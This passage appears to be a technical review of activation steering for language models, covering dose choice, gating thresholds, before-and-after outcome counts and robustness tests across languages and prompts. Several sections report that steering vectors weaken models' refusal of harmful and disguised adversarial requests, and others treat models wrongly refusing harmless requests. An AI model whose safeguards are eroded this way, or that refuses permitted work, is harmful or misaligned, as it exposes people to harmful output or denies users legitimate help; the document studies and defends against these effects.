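
The best dose is 0.5 if a correction is worth one spoiled answer, 1 if it is worth five, and 2 if it is worth twenty. An engineer who cannot set this ratio can compare how many answers each increase corrects and spoils. Going from 0.5 to 1 corrects 60 more answers and spoils 78 more, which is justified if a correction is worth at least 1.3 spoiled answers. Going from 1 to 2 corrects only 30 more and spoils 490 more, so a correction would have to be worth more than 16.

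The best dose also depends on the mix of inputs. If 10 per cent of inputs were non-compliant, raising the dose from 0.5 to 1 would correct 300 more answers and spoil 72 more, so 1 would be the best dose even if correcting an answer counted no more than spoiling one. Two products with different users can therefore need different doses of the same vector.

Researchers often choose doses by rules that ignore this mix. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound harmful. They chose the dose that maximised the percentage of harmless requests answered minus the percentage of harmful requests answered. By the same rule, the best dose in the example above would be 2, because 75 − 6 is the largest difference, although that dose spoils almost four answers for each one it corrects. This rule is reasonable for comparing methods, but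 for a product, the two percentages should be weighted to reflect its own traffic.

### When a fixed dose is defensible

The gate from the earlier example catches 90 per cent of non-compliant inputs and misfires on 5 per cent of the rest. At a dose of 2, it would correct 135 answers and spoil 29, assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to how easily an answer changes. If corrected and spoiled answers are weighted equally, the net gain is 106, compared with 40 for the best fixed dose.

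The fixed dose corrects 15 answers that the gated one misses, but it spoils 559 more. It is the better choice if a correction is worth more than 37 spoiled answers, as it might be when failures are severe. That threshold falls to 3.7 if every dose spoils only a tenth as many answers. A poor detector also lowers the threshold. If the gate catches 60 per cent and misfires on 20 per cent, the fixed dose is better once a correction is worth more than 1.6 spoiled answers.

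A gate should also have to outperform a lower fixed dose, since both reduce harm. Sadeghi and Becker, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two using a vector that pushes models towards saying "I don't know". They wanted to replace wrong answers on PopQA with abstentions, so the compliant inputs were questions that a model already answered correctly. To find errors a model was unsure of, they sampled five more answers to each question and looked for wrong answers that recurred at most twice, where none of the six answers was correct.

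At full strength, the fixed dose raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on these uncertain errors and by 1 to 7 points on correct answers, depending on the model. It hardly changed abstention on errors that the model repeated consistently. The table compares the gate with a fixed dose that loses the same share of correct answers.

| Model | Extra abstentions on uncertain errors, gate | Extra abstentions, lower fixed dose |
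|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 points | 25 points |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 25 points | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 points | 15 points |

The gate did better on all three models, but the difference was large only on Qwen. On Gemma, the full fixed dose turned about 59 of 328 uncertain errors into abstentions and lost 5 of 644 correct answers. Adding the gate saved one of those five answers but lost about three of the 59 abstentions, a result too small for most engineers to build and maintain a classifier.

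### Finding the dose

The following procedure measures the quantities in the sum:

1. Run every test input several times without steering, and sort the inputs into groups by how often they comply.
2. Run them again without steering to set each group's baseline. Reusing the first runs would count lucky answers as harm, through regression to the mean.
3. Run the same inputs at a range of doses, including small ones.
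4. Find the dose at which the output degenerates, and discard everything above it.
5. From the remaining doses, choose the one with the highest net value that stays within a limit on lost quality.

The last two steps adapt a rule from Taimeskhanov and colleagues. They suggest first finding the largest dose that does not make the model clearly degenerate, for example by putting nearly all its probability on a few tokens or by ignoring the prompt. Within that range, the engineer picks the dose that makes the target concept most present while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

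Protecting compliant inputs requires two changes to the rule. The engineer should maximise net value rather than the concept's presence, which can keep rising while good answers become exaggerated, as in the business-plan example. The engineer should also set a separate quality limit for each group, because a dose can meet an average limit while most of the damage falls on one group.

In theory, the increase in loss at small doses grows with the square of the dose, which helps the engineer plan the sweep. If a dose of 0.5 raises cross-entropy on ordinary text by 0.01, a dose of 1 should raise it by about 0.04 and a dose of 2 by about 0.16. Limiting the increase to 0.05 would then allow a dose of about 1.1. These estimates hold only while the increase follows this pattern, so the engineer still has to measure the loss near the chosen dose.

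Sadeghi and Becker used a similar budget to compare vectors. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's steered and unsteered predictions on 200 neutral sentences. If the unsteered model predicts correctly, this divergence equals the expected increase in loss derived earlier. They then compared the vectors at doses that caused the same divergence, so that no vector could do better merely by disturbing the model more. They caution that equal divergence on neutral text does not guarantee equal disruption of a particular task.

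Detecting rare harms requires large test sets. If steering spoils none of n compliant inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. A clean result on 300 inputs is therefore consistent with a rate of 1 per cent, which is the difference between doses of 1 and 0.5 in the example. Ruling out a rate above 0.2 per cent takes about 1,500 inputs with none spoiled.

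Sorting inputs into groups is also imprecise. If the model answers a question correctly 15 per cent of the time, there is a 44 per cent chance that five samples will contain no correct answer. The "never complies" group will therefore include some inputs that occasionally comply.

### Placing the gate's threshold

A threshold fitted only to positive and negative examples can put ordinary text on the wrong side, as happened with StTP on Llama. *EquiSteer* (2026), which describes a method for reducing bias in image generators, includes neutral prompts when setting the threshold. The method's gate detects whether a prompt already specifies an attribute such as age, and its threshold is halfway between the average scores of neutral and attribute-specific prompts.

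Setting a gate's threshold midway between the average scores for non-compliant inputs and ordinary text ignores how widely the scores vary. Suppose those averages are 4 and 0, and the scores for ordinary text have a standard deviation of 1.5. A threshold of 2 would fire on 9 per cent of ordinary text. An engineer who wants a misfire rate of 1 per cent would set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the ordinary scores, which is about 3.5, and check how many non-compliant inputs the gate still catches.

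The ordinary text must also be varied. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) shows why with watermark detectors, which also raise false alarms. A threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of unwatermarked text, set using only one model's output, flagged 0.9 per cent of that output but 4.7 per cent of human writing. Calibrating on four kinds of text kept every false-alarm rate near 1 per cent, with a modest loss in detection. Across 9,800 compliant inputs, the difference between 1 and 4.7 per cent is about 360 extra misfires.

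The final score should come from data that were not used to set the threshold. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. It fixed the layer and dose, chose the threshold on a separate set of 100 images, and then scored the result on images it had not used before.

One could also train a gate to predict whether steering will help or harm each input. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports an early test on Gemma 3 12B. When a case that steering rescued was paired with one that it harmed, attention-head activity correctly distinguished them about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This signal gives some warning of harm, but the two groups overlap too much for it to protect compliant inputs by itself.

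### Counting outcomes before and after

An average score doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) sorts answers into four outcomes: right before and after, right then wrong, wrong then right, and wrong both times. Only the second and third change accuracy, and they can cancel out. In one test of agent memory in *After the Fix* (2026), correcting the agent's stored experience left the success rate at 45 per cent, although ten of the 100 tasks went from success to failure and another ten from failure to success.

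*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) applied this kind of accounting to steering. The models had to choose between calling a tool, asking for more information, answering directly and declining. A gate detected signs of particular mistakes and applied a vector for each. The table covers Phi-3.5-mini's decisions on which the gate fired.

| Before steering | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
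|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 41 | 52 | 93 |
| Wrong | 107 | 93 | 200 |

Steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but it also made more than half of the initially correct decisions it was applied to wrong. In a typical case, the user had supplied every detail needed for a flight search, but the steered model asked for more information instead of searching. Of the 93 decisions that were wrong both with and without steering, 46 changed from one mistake to another. If mistakes differ in severity, an evaluator should count these changes separately.

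The harm rate also depends on the denominator. The 52 spoiled decisions are 56 per cent of the correct decisions that the gate touched, which measures the risk when the gate misfires. They are 20 per cent of all 264 correct decisions, which measures the overall effect. Even with the gate's confidence threshold raised to 0.9, steering still spoiled more than half of the correct decisions it touched.

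For three other models, Li and Li set the criteria for success before running the final test. Among other conditions, the vector had to beat 59 random vectors of the same size and spoil no more than 5 per cent of all correct decisions. More than half of the mistakes that steering changed had to become correct, even at the lower end of the confidence interval.

Only Qwen3 8B passed. Steering corrected 38 of its decisions and spoiled none of the 211 that were already right. The gate fired on only six of those 211, which is good evidence that it rarely misfired. But six misfires without a failure are weak evidence that misfires were harmless, because they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39 per cent.

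Random sampling can also produce changes that steering did not cause. An input that complies on 95 per cent of unsteered runs will comply on one run and fail on the next almost 5 per cent of the time. A second table, built from two unsteered runs, shows how many changes to expect by chance.

Minimising spoiled answers is not a good goal on its own either. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) compares two methods for models that accept corrections to the intermediate concepts behind their predictions. In all 21 comparisons, the less harmful method lost more in benefit than it avoided in harm.

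### Comparing the schemes

The four schemes differ mainly in what the engineer must know before using them.

| Scheme | What the engineer must know | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One dose that suits the whole mix of inputs | Almost none | Pushes compliant inputs as hard as the rest |
| Conditional | Which inputs need correction | Labelled examples, varied ordinary text and a classifier | Misfires on unfamiliar inputs, or detects the topic instead of the failure |
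| Magnitude-aware | Where the target lies, and whether moving towards it improves the answer | Calibration and a few dot products per token | Moves good answers towards a badly placed target |
| Adaptive | The dose each input needs, or a reliable sign that the answer has improved | From a few dot products to several model runs per token | Corrects the measured signal while the answer stays bad or gets worse |

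Computation is rarely the main obstacle. Even Kang and Kim's token-by-token search slowed the model only modestly, and in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* the controller needed negligible computation compared with running the robot's model. The method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a chosen alignment with the target while disturbing patterns common in general text as little as possible, and it added 0.9 to 4 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. Collecting labels and recalibrating whenever the model changes are likely to be more work than running any of these methods.

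A sensible order is to start with a low fixed dose and add more complex methods only when the outcome table shows a need for them. If most of the losses come from compliant inputs, a gate is the natural next step. If the gate selects the right inputs but some need a much larger push than others, the engineer can test whether the required dose varies with the projection, as it did for the jailbreaks in AdaSteer. A search makes sense when software can check the answer with little computation, as with formatting instructions.

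### Testing under new conditions

A dose that protects compliant inputs in one test may not protect them when the prompt, language or task changes. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. *General specificity* means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. *Control specificity* means that it preserves closely related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to reduce wrongful refusals. *Robust specificity* means that it still preserves this related behaviour when conditions change.

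In Goyal and Daumé's refusal tests, described earlier, control specificity mostly held but robust specificity did not. Resistance to adversarial prompts fell in all 20 combinations of method and model, even with versions of the methods designed to preserve correct refusals. They found that disguised harmful requests resembled harmless ones inside the model, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to disguised harmful ones.

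The same pattern appeared in a task unrelated to security, in which models were steered to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The steered models could still answer from memory when there was no text, but irrelevant text misled them more often than before steering. This problem would not have shown up in a control set without irrelevant text.

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) set one dose for each method on calibration data and kept it for every later test. To pass, a method had to control the target behaviour, preserve general ability and keep working when the researchers changed the prompt. When they compared two methods on four models, with refusal as the target, all eight combinations failed the control test. Four preserved general ability, and one passed the test with changed prompts.

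These verdicts are probably too harsh for two reasons. Ding and colleagues chose the dose that gave the most control without considering its side effects, so a lower dose might have preserved more ability. Their robustness score also divides the probability of the target answer after the input changes by its probability before. In the hardest test, which encoded the question, that probability fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance level for two answers. A small model may be unable to read the encoded question even without steering, so the score needs an unsteered comparison.

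The benchmark may be too lenient, because a net gain in accuracy can hide answers that got worse. One method raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy on refusal questions from 66 to 78 per cent, but some answers may still have gone from right to wrong. Ding and colleagues report how much results vary across inputs, but readers cannot tell from the variance which answers got worse.

The broadest of these evaluations, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), compares 23 methods on 15 measures using two Gemma 2 models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues chose each method's dose on English prompts and then applied it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows four methods on the 2-billion-parameter model. A judge scored each measure from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes from the unsteered model in the same language.

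| Method | Gain in target concept: English | Other languages | Loss of relevance: English | Other languages | Loss of fluency: English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR (gated vector) | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer (generated vector) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

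The difference-of-means method had the same effect on the target in every setting, but it did more than twice as much damage outside English. A researcher who measured only the target would have concluded that the dose transferred across languages. Relevance fell further in the other languages than in English for 11 of the 13 methods compared, and fluency fell further for 9.

A-PSR adjusts its steering strength for each token, and its loss of relevance grew by only about a fifth. This is encouraging for gates, but the gate may not be the reason, because A-PSR also steers every layer and learns its vectors by training. The test also has limited bearing on compliant inputs, because the target concepts often had little to do with the request and few answers would have shown them without steering. Forcing such concepts in would make some answers less relevant in any language.

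No activation-steering method in the study had a stronger effect than the written prompt without causing more side effects overall, on either model. A written prompt is therefore worth testing before an engineer builds anything more complicated. The outcome table also needs to be redone for each language and setting, such as chat or agents, because the effective dose can differ between them.

### Repairing the vector

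*Steering Externalities* (2026) recommends treating a steering vector like a software patch and running safety tests before and after installing it. Even vectors built from harmless examples can weaken a model's resistance to adversarial prompts. As a preliminary remedy, the paper mixes harmful prompts into the data used to build the vector, which reduced the problem and kept the model useful on harmless requests.

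Another idea is to remove the part of the vector that interferes with refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that removing the known refusal direction restored safety only partly. Steering vectors also increased wrongful refusals in that study, so the same intervention can worsen behaviour both on harmful requests the model already refused and on harmless requests it already answered.

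Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for the harmful component instead of assuming what it was. If r̂ is a direction of length 1, the repaired vector is

v* = v − (r̂·v)r̂

They chose r̂ to restore refusals of harmful requests, provided that the repaired vector kept most of its intended effect and did not increase refusals of harmless prompts. A Lagrange multiplier enforced each limit. The second limit penalises wrongful refusals, which the difference of means does not do.

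Average resistance to adversarial prompts, including kinds not used in training, rose above the unsteered level in two Qwen models and came close to it in a Llama model. The method shares the acronym CAST with Conditional Activation Steering but has no gate, so the repaired vector still pushes every input equally. Its protection therefore depends on finding a direction that produces the target behaviour without disturbing other behaviour.

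Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, changed the model instead of the vector. They replaced part of one layer with a network trained to respond to steering, preserve the model's normal response to harmful requests while steered, and reproduce the original model's output when unsteered. Engineers can then fit an ordinary steering vector inside the replacement.

With one method that optimises vectors for the target alone, the share of harmful requests that led to harmful answers fell from 42 to 14 per cent on Gemma 3 4B and from 35 to 13 per cent on Gemma 3 12B, and the vectors still had their intended effect. The requests came from three datasets that Yu and colleagues had kept out of training, so the protection extended to new harmful requests. However, they had trained it specifically for that kind of behaviour. An engineer who also wants to preserve honest agreement would have to add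 examples of it to the training set and test for it separately.
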